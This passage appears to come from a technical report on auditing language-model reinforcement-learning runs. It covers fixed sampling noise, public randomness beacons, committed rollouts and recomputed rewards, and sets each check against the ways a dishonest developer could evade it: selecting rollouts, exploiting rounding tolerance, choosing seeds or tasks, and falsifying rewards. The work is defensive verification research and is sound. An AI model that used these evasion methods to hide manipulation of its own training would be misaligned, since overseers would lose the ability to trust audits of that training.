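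These tests sometimes reject honest rollouts, because sampling occasionally produces unlikely text. Grail treats a mismatch in the hidden states as a hard failure and bans the worker immediately. It treats a low 10th percentile as a soft failure and penalizes the worker only if a significant fraction of its sampled rollouts fail in the same six-minute window. This tolerance is sensible for a network, but a developer can exploit it. If honest rollouts fail 1% of the time and the verifier tolerates a 5% failure rate, the developer can write about 4% of the rollouts in every batch by hand.

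The right thresholds are also uncertain. Templar Research describes a second pile near zero as common in large model families, but Jaghouar and colleagues treat it as a sign of cheating. Neither gives error rates for these tests. The honest distribution probably also shifts during training, as the policy concentrates probability on fewer answers. A verifier could allow for this by generating fresh rollouts from each checkpoint it tests and setting the threshold from those.

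Grail also requires the probabilities that a worker reports to match those of the correct checkpoint. This check would expose false probabilities that a prover could use to keep chosen tokens out of the update. INTELLECT-2's trainer instead computes the probabilities itself at the start of each update.

*LOGIC* (Singh, 2025), a scheme from the company Inference.net, extends this idea to tokens the model did not choose. The worker reports the probabilities of the 20 or so most likely tokens at every position. The verifier recomputes them at ten random positions and compares the two sets with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. In the company's own experiment, with a pass mark of 0.95, honest workers scored above 0.999, a quantized version of the model scored 0.150, and a smaller model scored 0.006.

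Singh presents the method as protection against a worker that generates text with a model that needs less compute. The test catches this if the worker reports that model's probabilities, but the worker could instead run the correct model over the finished text and report the correct probabilities. Only the low probabilities of the tokens it chose would then reveal the substitution. Templar Research names LOGIC as a promising basis for its next checks, and acknowledges that it has not yet formally ruled out every way of substituting another model.

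### Selected rollouts

A prover who generates rollouts honestly but reports only some of them passes all these tests. The hidden states match because the correct weights produced them, the probabilities have the usual shape, and the policy really sampled the ending.

Selection could make failures more common, because a rollout that pushes the weights strongly tends to contain unlikely tokens. If an honest rollout fails a test with probability $f$ and the prover keeps one of $N$ candidates, the kept one fails with probability at most $Nf$, because it can fail only if at least one candidate does. With $f = 1\%$ and four candidates, this limit is 4%. The prover can also run the test itself and discard failures before choosing. It would then have to keep a failing rollout only if all four candidates failed, which happens about once in 100 million times. A record with no failures might look suspicious,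 since a batch of 1,000 honest rollouts should contain about ten and would very rarely contain none, so a careful prover would leave a few in.

A verifier could instead compare a whole batch with fresh rollouts it draws from the same checkpoint. Karvonen and colleagues describe tests of this kind that other researchers built to check commercial AI services. For each prompt, one test draws a single text from the service and typically 100 from a trusted copy of the model, then ranks the service's text among them by probability. If the service runs the same model, every rank should come up equally often over many prompts. But the test uses only the texts' probabilities. If a prover favours rollouts that begin with a greeting, and those are neither more nor less probable than the others, the ranks will still be evenly spread.

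The verifier could also count the greetings. In the earlier example, the policy began half its rollouts with a greeting, while the prover kept right answers only with one and wrong answers only without. The share of greetings in the record falls from a half to a quarter, which the verifier would notice after a few dozen rollouts. The prover can repair this by also keeping some wrong answers with a greeting. If a third of the wrong answers have one, the overall share is a half again, and the greeting weight receives

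$$0.75 \times 0.5 + 3 \times (-0.25) \times \left(\tfrac13 \times 0.5 - \tfrac23 \times 0.5\right) = 0.5$$

instead of 0.75. The training still encourages the greeting, at two-thirds of the previous strength. Now the verifier would have to count greetings separately among right and wrong answers, and it would have to suspect greetings in the first place.

Without such a suspicion, the verifier would have to check every direction in which the weights could move. Among a million independent directions, honest sampling produces a deviation of about five standard deviations in at least one. The mild selection described earlier, in which the prover generates 10% more rollouts than it reports, produces a deviation of only 5.6 standard deviations after 100 batches. The verifier's estimate of what honest training would have done is also noisy, so a deviation of that size would hardly stand out.

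Discarding rollouts is also normal practice. Grail's workers generate three to four times as many rollouts as the trainer can use. The trainer discards groups in which every rollout has the same reward, ranks the rest by a published measure of how much the model can learn from them, and keeps the highest-ranked groups. A verifier who learned that a developer had discarded most of its rollouts would still have to find out whether the developer had followed its stated selection rule.

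## Fixing the randomness used to generate rollouts

A verifier who sees only a rollout can test whether the model could have written it, but can't tell whether it was the first draw or the best of a hundred. A prover can therefore pass the test while reporting only the rollouts it prefers. If someone other than the prover supplies the random numbers, then the weights, the task and those numbers determine a single text, apart from rounding errors, and the verifier can check whether the prover reported that text.

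### Drawing a token with fixed noise

Most software for running language models, including the widely used vLLM, draws tokens with a method called the Gumbel-max trick. For every token $i$ in the vocabulary, the software takes a random number $u_i$ between 0 and 1, turns it into noise $g_i$, adds the noise to the logarithm of the token's probability $p_i$, and picks the token with the highest total:

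$$g_i = -\ln(-\ln u_i), \qquad t = \arg\max_i\,(\ln p_i + g_i)$$

Suppose the policy is about to write its answer to 17 × 24 and considers three tokens possible.

| Token | Probability $p$ | $\ln p$ | Random number $u$ | Noise $g$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 408 | 0.6 | −0.51 | 0.30 | −0.19 | −0.70 |
| 398 | 0.3 | −1.20 | 0.80 | 1.50 | 0.30 |
| 418 | 0.1 | −2.30 | 0.55 | 0.51 | −1.79 |

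The software writes 398, although 408 was twice as likely. Over many repetitions with fresh random numbers, it would write 408 in 60% of cases, 398 in 30% and 418 in 10%. To see why, treat $-\ln u_i$ as an exponential random waiting time with an average of 1. Dividing it by $p_i$ gives a waiting time with an average of $1/p_i$, and the token with the highest total has the shortest of these times. Because the rates $p_i$ add up to 1, token $i$ has the shortest time with probability $p_i$. The trick therefore samples exactly from the policy, and the formula for the update still holds.

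The $u_i$ can be pseudorandom. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual method, in which the software hashes a seed together with the token's position and expands the result into numbers that look random. Anyone with the seed can generate the same numbers.

To check a rollout, the verifier runs the checkpoint once over the finished text, as in the tests without a shared seed, then adds the noise at every position and sees whether the reported token has the highest total. The verifier always works from the prover's text, so a mismatch at one position doesn't invalidate the comparison at the next.

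Suppose the prover wants credit for a right answer and reports 408. A test on token probabilities would find nothing wrong, since 408 is the most likely token. A verifier who has the noise can see that 398 should have won by about 1. The chance that the fixed noise produces a particular text equals the probability the policy gives that text. If the prover writes a 1,000-token solution by hand and the policy gives each token a probability of 90%, that chance is about $10^{-46}$.

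Some software, including Hugging Face's, uses a single random number per position instead. It lays the probabilities end to end, so that 408 covers 0 to 0.6, 398 covers 0.6 to 0.9, and 418 covers 0.9 to 1. A random number of 0.72 gives 398. Fixing that number constrains the prover in the same way.

### Commit first, then draw

The noise constrains the prover only if the prover cannot influence it and has already fixed everything else. One round of training would run as follows.

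1. The prover publishes a hash of the checkpoint, along with the tasks, the number of rollouts for each task, and the sampling settings.
2. A public random value appears, which nobody could have predicted in step 1.
3. The prover hashes that value together with its own published hash, the task, the number of the rollout and the position in the text. The result sets the noise.
4. The prover generates the rollouts and publishes a hash of them before a deadline.
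5. The prover computes the update, which gives the next checkpoint, and the round starts again.

The hash has to include the rollout number because otherwise four attempts at the same task would use the same noise and produce identical text.

Auditors in other settings already require a commitment before the random value is known. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026) describes this practice in committee selection and election audits. It also gives a recipe from the randomness beacon of NIST, the US standards institute: an organization publishes a statement $S$, waits for a later beacon value $R$, and uses the hash of $S$ and $R$ as the seed. *VeriLLM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses the same order for outsourced language models, where workers sign hashes of their hidden states before random numbers decide which entries the verifiers compare.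 In all these cases the random value selects what to inspect, whereas for rollouts it determines the data itself.

The scheme also means a prover cannot use a claimed machine crash as an excuse to replace a batch it dislikes. With fixed noise, restarting from the same checkpoint gives the same rollouts, so an honest prover loses only time and the verifier has no reason to accept different ones.

NIST's beacon publishes 512 random bits every minute, according to *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* (2025). A prover that commits at an arbitrary moment would wait half a minute on average for the next bits. Over a thousand steps, its chips would sit idle for about eight hours unless they had other work to do. A run with short steps would need a source that publishes more often.

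The parties also have to trust whoever publishes the value. *Verifiable Random Sampling* (2026) points out that a beacon's users generally have no proof that a value is fresh if all its operators are corrupt. The verifier could send its own random number, but outsiders then couldn't rule out that it had colluded with the prover. A common remedy is to XOR the values of several beacons, so that the result is random if any one of them is. Each beacon's operators have to fix their value before they see the others, or the last to publish could choose the outcome.

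### Seeds that the prover can influence

Fixing the noise provides almost no protection if the prover picks the seed. The prover can try 100 seeds for each place in the batch, keep the rollout it prefers, and report the seed that produced it, and every token will match. *EigenAI* (2026), a system for reproducible inference, records the seed in a receipt so that users can confirm that an output matches the declared seed. This works for a customer who supplied the seed, but the receipt doesn't show how many other seeds a prover tried.

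The verifier might instead publish the noise for the whole run at the start. The prover can't change that noise, but it can still change the weights slightly, because re-execution accepts any checkpoint within the tolerance. It can nudge the weights, see which rollouts result, and nudge again. Even a small nudge can change many rollouts, because once one token differs, the policy continues from a different text. If a nudge flips only one token in 1,000, it still changes about 63% of all 1,000-token rollouts. And since a model has far more weights than a batch has tokens that a small nudge could flip, a patient prover could in principle look for a nudge that flips the tokens it wants and leaves the rest alone.

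Computing the noise from the hash of the checkpoint would avoid the need for a beacon, but the prover could keep altering the checkpoint until it got noise that suited it. The design resembles that of Choi and colleagues, who compute the seed for pretraining from the hash of the dataset. The prover can't predict a hash, so it can't design weights that give a particular noise. But changing the last digit of a single weight gives an entirely new hash and entirely new noise, while leaving the model practically the same and well within the tolerance. A model with a billion weights has a billion last digits to change, alone or in combination, so the prover won't run out of variations to try.

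Choi and colleagues' rule also lets the prover try many seeds, which does little harm in pretraining. With rollouts, though, each new seed gives the prover another batch to choose from. If it generates 100 whole batches and keeps the one that moves the update furthest in the direction it wants, the update shifts by about 2.5 standard deviations of an honest update. That is a tenth of the shift from choosing each rollout separately, but after 100 steps the total shift reaches 25 standard deviations of the honest total. Training that repeats bit for bit, as in the OPEN-1B run, would prevent this, since only one checkpoint could follow from each step. The prover could then vary only the start of the run, and each attempt would need a new run.

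A beacon closes the gap without exact arithmetic, provided the rules give the prover no other way to choose among batches. A prover who could publish 100 hashes of slightly different checkpoints and later reveal only one would again have 100 batches to choose from. The prover must therefore enter a single hash per step in a public log that nobody can edit. The rules must also say which beacon value counts, for example the first one after the log's timestamp. Otherwise, the prover could wait for a value it liked, and a beacon that publishes every minute would give it 1,440 tries a day.

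### Measuring a mismatch

Rounding occasionally makes two honest computations give the highest total to different tokens, so the verifier can't reject a rollout for one mismatched token. It has to distinguish these mismatches from cheating.

Karvonen and colleagues propose a score for this in DiFR, published in November 2025. Let $\ell_i$ be the raw value that the verifier's copy of the model gives token $i$, before conversion to probabilities, and let $T$ be the temperature, a setting that makes sampling more or less varied. The total is $z_i = \ell_i + T g_i$. If the prover reports token $t^*$, the score is

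$$\min\big(\max_i z_i - z_{t^*},\; \Delta_{\max}\big)$$

The score is zero when the reported token has the highest total, and otherwise equals the gap between the highest total and that token's total. In the multiplication example, a prover who reported 408 would score about 1. The cap $\Delta_{\max}$ keeps a few extreme values from dominating the average. A well-chosen cap could cut the number of tokens needed for detection by more than a factor of five.

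They generated texts of up to 512 tokens from 2,000 prompts with Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B, and Qwen3-30B-A3B, a larger model that uses only some of its parts for each token. Then they repeated this with deliberate faults. They rounded the weights to 4 bits, rounded the model's cache of intermediate results to 8 bits, raised the temperature from 1.0 to 1.1, or used the wrong seed. The table gives the results for the largest model, which was the hardest case. Each figure is the probability that a faulty batch of tokens scores higher than an honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

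| Fault | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong seed | 0.9999 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Weights rounded to 4 bits | 0.978 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Cache rounded to 8 bits | 0.832 | 0.979 | 1.000 |
| Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 0.528 | 0.624 | 0.769 |

Detecting a wrong seed matters most here, because a rollout that the prover selected from several attempts comes from the right model but uses the wrong noise. About 100 tokens are enough to detect this, so the verifier can test rollouts one at a time, and the prover can't hide a few selected ones among honest ones. Only a minority of tokens provide the evidence. Even with the wrong seed, 76% of Llama's tokens and 85% of the larger Qwen model's matched the verifier's, because the policy gave them probabilities so close to 1 that the noise made almost no difference.

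A cheater can defeat simpler tests by tuning the temperature. Karvonen and colleagues adjusted the temperature of a degraded Llama model until its tokens were, on average, as probable as honest ones. A test based on token probabilities then did little better than chance at telling the two kinds of token apart, but the seeded score still distinguished them.

The two smaller models' scores stayed much the same on two types of NVIDIA GPU, the A100 and the H200, on one chip or four, and with different software. The 30-billion-weight model was more sensitive to these changes. When generation and checking used identical hardware and software, about 99.9% of its tokens matched, and a few thousand tokens were enough to detect even the small temperature change. The match rate fell to 97% when the text was generated on an A100 and checked on an H200, and to about 95% when it was generated with Hugging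 Face's software. A verifier who accepted all the vLLM set-ups as honest could no longer detect the temperature change reliably with the standard score.

Karvonen and colleagues also tested a rare bug that made the software ignore the probabilities 1% of the time and pick at random between the two top tokens. In the larger model, averaging the scores hid this bug, but it could be detected within 10,000 tokens with a statistic that counted only the most extreme scores. Altering a few tokens per rollout is more like this bug than like using a badly rounded model, so a verifier should check the extreme scores as well as the average.

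### The freedom that rounding leaves

In the multiplication example, the total for 398 was higher by a wide margin. If the noise for 408 had been 0.80 instead of −0.19, the totals would have been 0.289 and 0.296, and a small rounding difference could have changed which token was chosen. The verifier has to accept both tokens in such a case, so the prover can choose between them.

The number of acceptable texts grows quickly with length. Rinberg and colleagues estimate that rounding allows more than one next token at about 2% of positions, and model each of these as a choice between two tokens. Each token adds, on average, 2% to the number of acceptable texts, since one text in 50 splits into two. After 1,000 tokens there are $1.02^{1000}$, or about 400 million. The same calculation with the mismatch rates from Karvonen and colleagues gives very different numbers.

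| Situation | Open positions | Acceptable texts of 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, same hardware and software | 0.1% | 3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.6% | 400 |
| Estimate by Rinberg and colleagues | 2% | 400 million |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, different software | 5% | $10^{21}$ |

The figures based on mismatch rates are probably too low, because two honest computations often agree even when the totals are close. The model also assumes that open positions occur independently of each other and of the task. Rinberg and colleagues warn that an adversary might find prompts with more open positions, which is one reason to use the public random value to select the tasks too.

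The check was designed to prevent theft of a model's weights. An insider who controls a company's servers could smuggle the weights out by encoding them in the choice of tokens, and fixing the noise leaves few choices to encode them in. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the check cut the information an insider could hide to less than 0.5% of what it would otherwise be, so a theft that took a day would take more than 200 days. Selecting rollouts needs far less information. Picking the best of 100 candidates takes only 6.6 bits, and 20 positions where the check accepts either of two tokens supply about 20 bits. A limit that makes theft impractical can therefore still let a developer select rollouts almost freely.

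The prover does lose control over where the choices fall. At Llama's rate, the first open position comes after about 160 tokens on average, and everything before it is fixed. Suppose the verifier accepts any token that scores 0.15 or less, as 99.9% of Llama's honest tokens did. If the greeting from the earlier example has a probability of one half, its total falls within 0.15 of the alternative's in only about 7% of rollouts, so the prover can choose the greeting in those rollouts instead of in all of them. Features that appear late in a long text are much less protected, because the prover can choose a different token at an earlier open position and let the policy write a new ending.

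The rare large scores are a greater problem. Even when Llama generated and checked the texts on the same type of GPU, about one honest token in 10,000 had a score of 1.9 or more. Another four in 10,000 fell outside the set of likely tokens that the sampling settings allowed, though the verifier can check whether these were near the cutoff. If the verifier rejected every rollout containing a score of 1.9 or more, it would reject nearly 10% of honest 1,000-token rollouts. If it tolerated the usual number, it would have to allow about ten such tokens in a batch of 100 rollouts.

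An honest prover uses up this allowance by accident, but a dishonest one can run the verifier's check on its own rollouts, regenerate any that contain accidental mismatches, and use the allowance for deliberate changes instead. Ten tokens are enough to reverse the greeting in up to ten of the 100 rollouts, which is roughly the scale of the mild selection described earlier.

Looser matching rules leave more room to choose tokens. *Gumbel Substitution* (2026) uses fixed noise to check rollouts from untrusted workers, and trains on a rollout if at least 90% of its uncertain tokens match and none scores above 8. It counts a token as uncertain if the policy gave no option a probability of 99% or more. If a 1,000-token rollout has 200 uncertain positions, a worker can replace 20 of them. The limit of 8 hardly restricts the replacements, since about 99.9% of Llama's tokens from the wrong seed scored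 8 or less in Karvonen and colleagues' tests. The scheme grades a rollout again if any token scores above 3, but only after the update, so the second grade affects the worker's pay and not the training. The thresholds are provisional and meant to discourage workers from cheating for money. They would be too loose for checking a developer that wants to steer its own model.

Accepting rollouts from older checkpoints gives the prover more freedom, even when the arithmetic is exact. If a verifier allowed any of the last five checkpoints, the number that Jaghouar and colleagues kept available to their workers, the prover could choose among up to five texts for each place in the batch.

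### Making the search harder, or the arithmetic exact

The verifier can slow the prover's search for a useful text among the acceptable ones. If the noise depends only on the seed and the position, the prover knows all of it as soon as the public value appears. Rinberg and colleagues suggest also hashing in the text written so far. The prover then learns the noise for a position only after choosing every earlier token, and it has to follow each branch separately to see where it leads. They also require the server to produce tokens at a minimum speed, so that it has no time to explore. In training, the deadline for publishing the rollouts serves the same purpose. A prover with just enough chips for an honest run could examine only a few alternatives, but one with spare chips that the verifier doesn't know about could examine many.

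The alternative is to remove the rounding differences. *EigenAI* reports 10,000 runs on two machines with NVIDIA H100 chips in which the raw values and the tokens matched bit for bit. When one machine used an A100 instead, the raw values differed by about $10^{-7}$, so the system would assign verifiers by chip type. Bit-for-bit agreement takes deliberate engineering. In *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), 20 repetitions of a model's answers on the same inputs produced 16 identical texts and four different ones.

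Exact arithmetic would leave the prover with one acceptable text for each place in the batch. To check that text, the verifier would need the same type of chip, the same software, and details of any shortcuts the prover used. One common shortcut is speculative decoding, in which a small model proposes several tokens and the large one accepts or replaces them. Karvonen and colleagues did not test speculative decoding, but they outline a check in which the server labels each token as accepted, replaced or added by the large model. The verifier should recompute these labels from the seed as well, because a prover that could misreport them would regain some choice over the text.

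Cryptography could spare the verifier from repeating the calculation. *Sable* (2026) describes a mathematical proof that a language model's output is exact to the bit. The verifier recomputes the seed and the sampling numbers itself and checks the proof against them, so the developer cannot exploit rounding. But such methods are slow. In *Seal, Then Sample*, which proves only a random sample of the calculation, a single recorded run of Llama-2-70B took about 13.9 hours, nearly all of it spent producing the integer record of the calculation that the proof draws on. Checking the proof took 46 seconds.

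## Checking tasks, rewards and discarded rollouts

Fixed sampling noise ties each text to one checkpoint and one task, but it doesn't determine which tasks the model gets, what reward each text earns, or which texts enter the update. A prover who controls these choices can still steer the training, even if every token matches the noise.

### How one reward changes a whole group

GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each rollout's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In the multiplication example, one of four rollouts is right, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. If the prover also marks the second rollout, which answered 398, as right, the average and the standard deviation both become 0.5.

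| Rollout | Final answer | True reward | Advantage | Reported reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 408 | 1 | +1.73 | 1 | +1 |
| $x_2$ | 398 | 0 | −0.58 | 1 | +1 |
| $x_3$ | 418 | 0 | −0.58 | 0 | −1 |
| $x_4$ | 308 | 0 | −0.58 | 0 | −1 |

One false reward has changed all four weights. The update now encourages 398 as strongly as the right answer, 408, whose weight has fallen by 42%. It also discourages the other two wrong answers 73% more strongly than it should. If the prover instead marked the right answer as wrong, all four rewards and advantages would be 0, and the task would not affect the update.

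The verifier should therefore compute the advantages itself, which takes every reward in the group.

### Who picks the tasks

In INTELLECT-2, Jaghouar and colleagues wanted to stop workers from picking easy problems or ones they had already solved. Each worker's software draws its problems from a seed:

$$\text{seed} = \text{node address} \times \text{step} + \text{number of submissions for this step}$$

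Validators repeat the draw, which the worker cannot influence, and check that the worker used the right problems. For example, a worker with address 1,234 (real addresses are far longer) that has already made three submissions at step 50 gets the seed 61,703.

A developer who runs every node can influence which problems are drawn. It can create as many addresses as it likes and decide which nodes submit and how often. The formula contains no unpredictable number, so the developer can work out before the run which problems each address will get at each step. Suppose one seed sets all 256 problems for a step, and a tenth of the pool favours a behaviour the developer wants to strengthen. A fair draw contains about 26 such problems. A developer with 1,000 addresses who submits from the one with the most such problems gets about 41, and can do the same at the next step.

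Before the run, the prover hashes the whole pool of tasks in a fixed order. The public random value that sets the sampling noise can then also pick the tasks at each step, so the prover can't choose which ones to use.

The draw also has to cover anything in the prompt that varies. INTELLECT-2's prompts included a target number of thinking tokens, and the reward fell by 0.0003 for every token above or below it. A correct answer of 4,000 tokens earns 1 if the target was 4,000, but −0.8 if the target was 10,000. So a prover who picks the targets and knows roughly how much the model tends to write can heavily influence the rewards without falsifying any.

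The developer still chooses the pool of tasks, and honest developers prune it. Jaghouar and colleagues found that training a small model on an unfiltered set of mathematics problems barely raised its reward. The reward rose significantly once they kept only problems that the starting model had solved in one to four of eight attempts. A verifier can rerun a filter like this on a random sample of problems if the developer has kept the filtering model and fixed the randomness in its sampling. The verifier can also run the starting checkpoint on a few hundred tasks from a required block of safety training and count how many it solves. This would expose a developer who filled the block with tasks that the model already solves every time.

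These checks don't test what the model learns from the tasks. If the right solutions to most of the programming problems happen to require one company's software, training will strengthen the model's preference for that software even when the draw is fair and the rewards are correct. The verifier has to read a sample of the tasks to notice this.

A developer might also train on tasks that aren't in any pool. *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards* (2025) studies a cross-check that needs no training log. The auditor has the finished model and its starting model, or a close equivalent, and tries to infer whether a particular prompt was used in training. The auditor sees token probabilities but not gradients, and must be able to tell whether a sampled answer is right. The signal is weak for prompts that the starting model already handled well, because training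 on them changes little. The auditor must also already have the suspect prompts, so the method can't find unknown tasks.

### Recomputing the rewards

For mathematics and code, the verifier can usually compute the rewards itself. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) describes the automatic checker as exact in these two fields. In other fields, the checker is something like a rubric, a learned judge or a hand-written program, which only approximates the real goal.

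INTELLECT-2 gave a task reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. A program had to pass all its tests, because partial credit might have rewarded a model for memorizing the public tests. In grail, according to Templar Research, validators recompute the reward for each rollout they sample and require the worker's reported reward to match. They also check that the worker answered the assigned prompt. Miahi and Belilovsky ran the same kind of network on programming tasks, with rewards that a verifier can also recompute, based on the share of tests passed and whether the code was syntactically valid.

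Bounds on reported values are a much weaker check. INTELLECT-2's validators require rewards and advantages to fall within set limits, which excludes absurd numbers. But 0 and 1 are both legitimate rewards, so a wrong answer reported with a reward of 1 passes. Limits on advantages let through even more false values. With pass-or-fail rewards and 16 rollouts per task, the largest possible advantage is $\sqrt{15}$ (about 3.87), when exactly one rollout is right. If eight are right, the only correct advantages are +1 and −1. Limits wide enough for a task with one right rollout would also accept 3.87 for a task with eight.

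To recompute rewards exactly, an auditor needs an exact record of how the prover graded. NVIDIA's *Reverify Rollouts* describes a tool that rescores stored rollouts without regenerating them. It is meant for developers comparing grading settings on the same texts, but an auditor could follow the same procedure. The tool needs a second file alongside the rollouts because many graders omit the expected answer from their output. One multiple-choice grader has a lenient mode and a strict mode, so the same text can earn different rewards. Another grader limits how long database queries can run, so a query that just finishes on one machine might time out on a slower one.

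The prover should therefore commit to the grader's code, its settings and the expected answers before the run, and the verifier should allow for occasional mismatches close to a time limit. Some graders also score all the rollouts for a task together, according to the documentation of Prime Intellect's training software. To recompute those rewards, the verifier needs the whole group, including any rollouts the prover discarded.

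Apart from such cases, a single wrong reward is evidence of an error or a lie, because the prover can't pass it off as a small numerical difference. If 1% of the rewards are false, a random sample of 300 will contain at least one false reward 95% of the time. When the reward comes from comparing a final number with the right answer, checking it takes so little computation that the verifier can recompute every reward.

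Checking that rewards are correct leaves much of each text unexamined. In the multiplication example, the program checks only the final number and ignores the working. But *Hail to the Thief* points out that a single advantage raises or lowers the probability of every token in a text, including those the program ignores. A greeting that no grader looks at can therefore become more common even in a run where every reward is correct.

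### Rewards from another model

For tasks without a checkable answer, such as writing a helpful reply, developers often train a second network, a reward model, to score the texts. A verifier who has the reward model's weights can run it again, but has to accept small differences caused by rounding. This lets the prover make tiny false changes to the scores, and dividing the scores by their spread magnifies those changes.

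*VRMaaS* (Liao, Xi and colleagues, 2026) attaches a cryptographic proof to each score. The owner of the reward model first publishes a commitment to its weights. The proof then shows that the reported score follows from those weights under a declared rounding method, and it ties the score to one request. This tie matters because a correct calculation can be attached to the wrong request, settings or model. Liao and colleagues swapped these and other details around an ordinary proof of a network's computation. The proof stayed valid through six kinds of swap, all of which VRMaaS rejected.

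They tested reward models with 1, 3 and 8 billion weights on a single NVIDIA A100 GPU. A complete proof took between 49.8 seconds (smallest model, 256-token text) and 206.1 seconds (largest model, 512-token text), and an auditor could check one in 1.94 to 5.11 seconds. INTELLECT-2 generated 4,096 rollouts per step, so proving every score at 206.1 seconds each would occupy one GPU for nearly ten days per step. Its rollouts also ran to thousands of tokens, far more than the 1,024 that Liao and colleagues tested. A prover could instead commit to all the scores and prove a random 1% of them, which would take a little over two hours per step at the same speed.

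The proof works with whole numbers, so its scores differ from those of the ordinary reward model. The two versions gave the higher score to the same answer in 93.5% to 99% of pairs, with the lowest agreement on the longest texts. The average gap between their scores ranged from 0.09 to 2.33 points. The prover should therefore train on the proved scores. Otherwise, the verifier would have to accept a gap of that size, which is far wider than GPU rounding would require.

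Whole-number arithmetic should give the same result on every chip, so a verifier who is allowed to see the reward model's weights can recompute the score exactly and needs no proof. The proof is mainly useful to a developer who wants to keep the reward model secret.

Liao and colleagues acknowledge that their proof doesn't cover the conversion of a text into the numbers that represent it inside the network. A dishonest prover might therefore run the reward model on the numbers for one text and label the score with another. The proof also doesn't show that the reward model is unbiased or hard to exploit. A developer could secretly train the reward model to score programs slightly higher if they use its own company's software. The committed model would then produce biased scores, so the developer wouldn't need to select rollouts or falsify any scores. To detect this, the verifier would have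 to test the reward model directly, for example with pairs of programs that differ only in the software they use, or demand a transcript of its training.

Some developers use a language model as a judge and read the score from its written verdict. NVIDIA's tool calls such a judge again whenever it rescores a rollout. The judge samples its words, so its second verdict can differ from the first unless the prover has also fixed the judge's sampling noise. If another company owns the judge, that company may have changed or withdrawn it by the time of the audit.

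### Discarded rollouts

A prover whose texts and rewards are all correct can still leave out rollouts it dislikes, and an earlier calculation showed that generating 10% more than it reports can be enough to steer a run. The verifier can't forbid discarding, because honest provers do it too. For example, Grail's trainer drops groups whose rewards are all equal and ranks the others by a mix of reward per token and the spread of advantages.

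INTELLECT-2 kept requesting rollouts until it had a full batch with non-zero advantages. Late in a run, this can mean discarding most rollouts. If the model solves a task 99% of the time and rewards are pass or fail, all 16 attempts succeed in 85% of groups. Those groups have zero advantages, so the trainer needs nearly seven groups for each one it keeps. A high discard rate is therefore weak evidence of cheating.

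The verifier can instead require the prover to commit to every rollout before filtering and to fix the filter rule before the run.

Suppose the prover draws 1,024 tasks to fill 256 places and generates 16 rollouts for each task, which makes 16,384 texts. It hashes every text, then hashes the results in pairs, and keeps hashing in pairs until one hash remains. This structure is called a Merkle tree, and the last hash is its root. Once the prover has published the root, it can show that any text belongs to the tree by supplying 14 more hashes.

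In *SciCheck*, the scientist commits to checkpoints with such trees. A later random value determines which segments will be checked, and the scientist may then delete the other checkpoints. The same order suits rollouts. The developer commits to them first, and a later random value determines which texts the verifier compares with the noise and which rewards it recomputes.

A prover could also keep all the text. At 5,000 tokens per rollout and four bytes per token, a thousand such steps would fill about 330 gigabytes. That is little more than five copies of INTELLECT-2's weights, at 62 gigabytes each.

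The root shows that the prover committed to these 16,384 texts, but not that it generated no others. Only the fixed noise stops it from generating many and keeping the best, because it allows one text for each task and rollout number, apart from rounding. The verifier then also knows how many texts the tree should contain, and a gap is suspicious. *OVIG* (2026), a scheme for checking outsourced training, assumes that the trainer keeps its evidence available. An audit of a developer needs a rule for missing evidence, and a missing file should count as a failed check. Otherwise the prover could discard rollouts it disliked and claim that a disk had failed.

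The verifier needs to check discarded rollouts as carefully as the ones the prover trained on. If the prover marks the only right answer in a group as wrong, all the rewards in the group become equal, and the stated rule then removes the group. A verifier who recomputed only the rewards used in the update would never find the false one. If the prover ranks groups to decide which to keep, it can publish the score of the lowest-ranked group it kept. The verifier can then recompute the scores of random kept and discarded groups and check that each is on the correct side of that cutoff.

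Even a fixed rule can leave the prover some choice. If the rule is "stop when the batch is full", the groups that finish first fill the batch, and the prover can influence which ones those are because it controls the speed of its own machines. The public value should therefore set the order of the tasks, and the prover should take groups in that order until the batch is full, even if it has to wait for a slow one. INTELLECT-2 split each step's 4,096 rollouts into eight updates of 512, and the public value could also decide which rollouts go into which update.

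The rule for discarding rollouts can be biased. Ranking by reward per token, for instance, favours short solutions, so it affects what the model learns much as a reward would. The verifier therefore has to judge the filter as well as the grader. A filter that uses only rewards and lengths is easy to recompute, but one that relies on another neural network has the same difficulties as a learned reward.

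### What nobody can replay

Many tasks now require the model to act, for example by running a command and using the output to decide what to do next. The rollout then contains output from the environment as well as the model's own tokens, and the fixed noise determines the model's tokens only when that output is given. A prover could insert a false search result that praises its company's software, and the model would continue from there. Every token the model wrote would still match the noise.

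The verifier can catch this if the environment is a program that starts from a recorded state, such as a game or an isolated computer with a known set of files. *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026) describes a log that allows this check for reinforcement learning in two environments. The log records every environment step and every update, with a hash of the weights before and after, and links the entries so that a later change to any of them would show. Replaying the environment from the recorded seeds must reproduce the logged steps. The paper acknowledges that this doesn't establish that the claimed training produced the log, or that the logging program recorded the run accurately.

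An auditor could borrow the way NVIDIA's tool classifies graders. A grader is "stateless" if its result depends only on the stored rollout and the settings. It is "unsupported" if it relied on information from the original session that no longer exists, so rescoring would give wrong results without any warning. Every grader is "unknown" until its developer declares otherwise, and by default the tool will not rescore with an unknown or unsupported one.

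Rollouts on live websites are harder to check, because a page may have changed by the time of the audit. The prover can avoid this by training on saved copies of pages that it hashed before the run. The verifier can then supply the same copies, but the model gets no training on the current web. If the model did use the live web, the verifier has only the prover's log of what each site returned.

If the other agents are copies of the policy or models with published weights, the prover can fix their noise too, and the verifier can replay the whole conversation. This isn't possible with a human user or a commercial model whose weights the verifier can't obtain.

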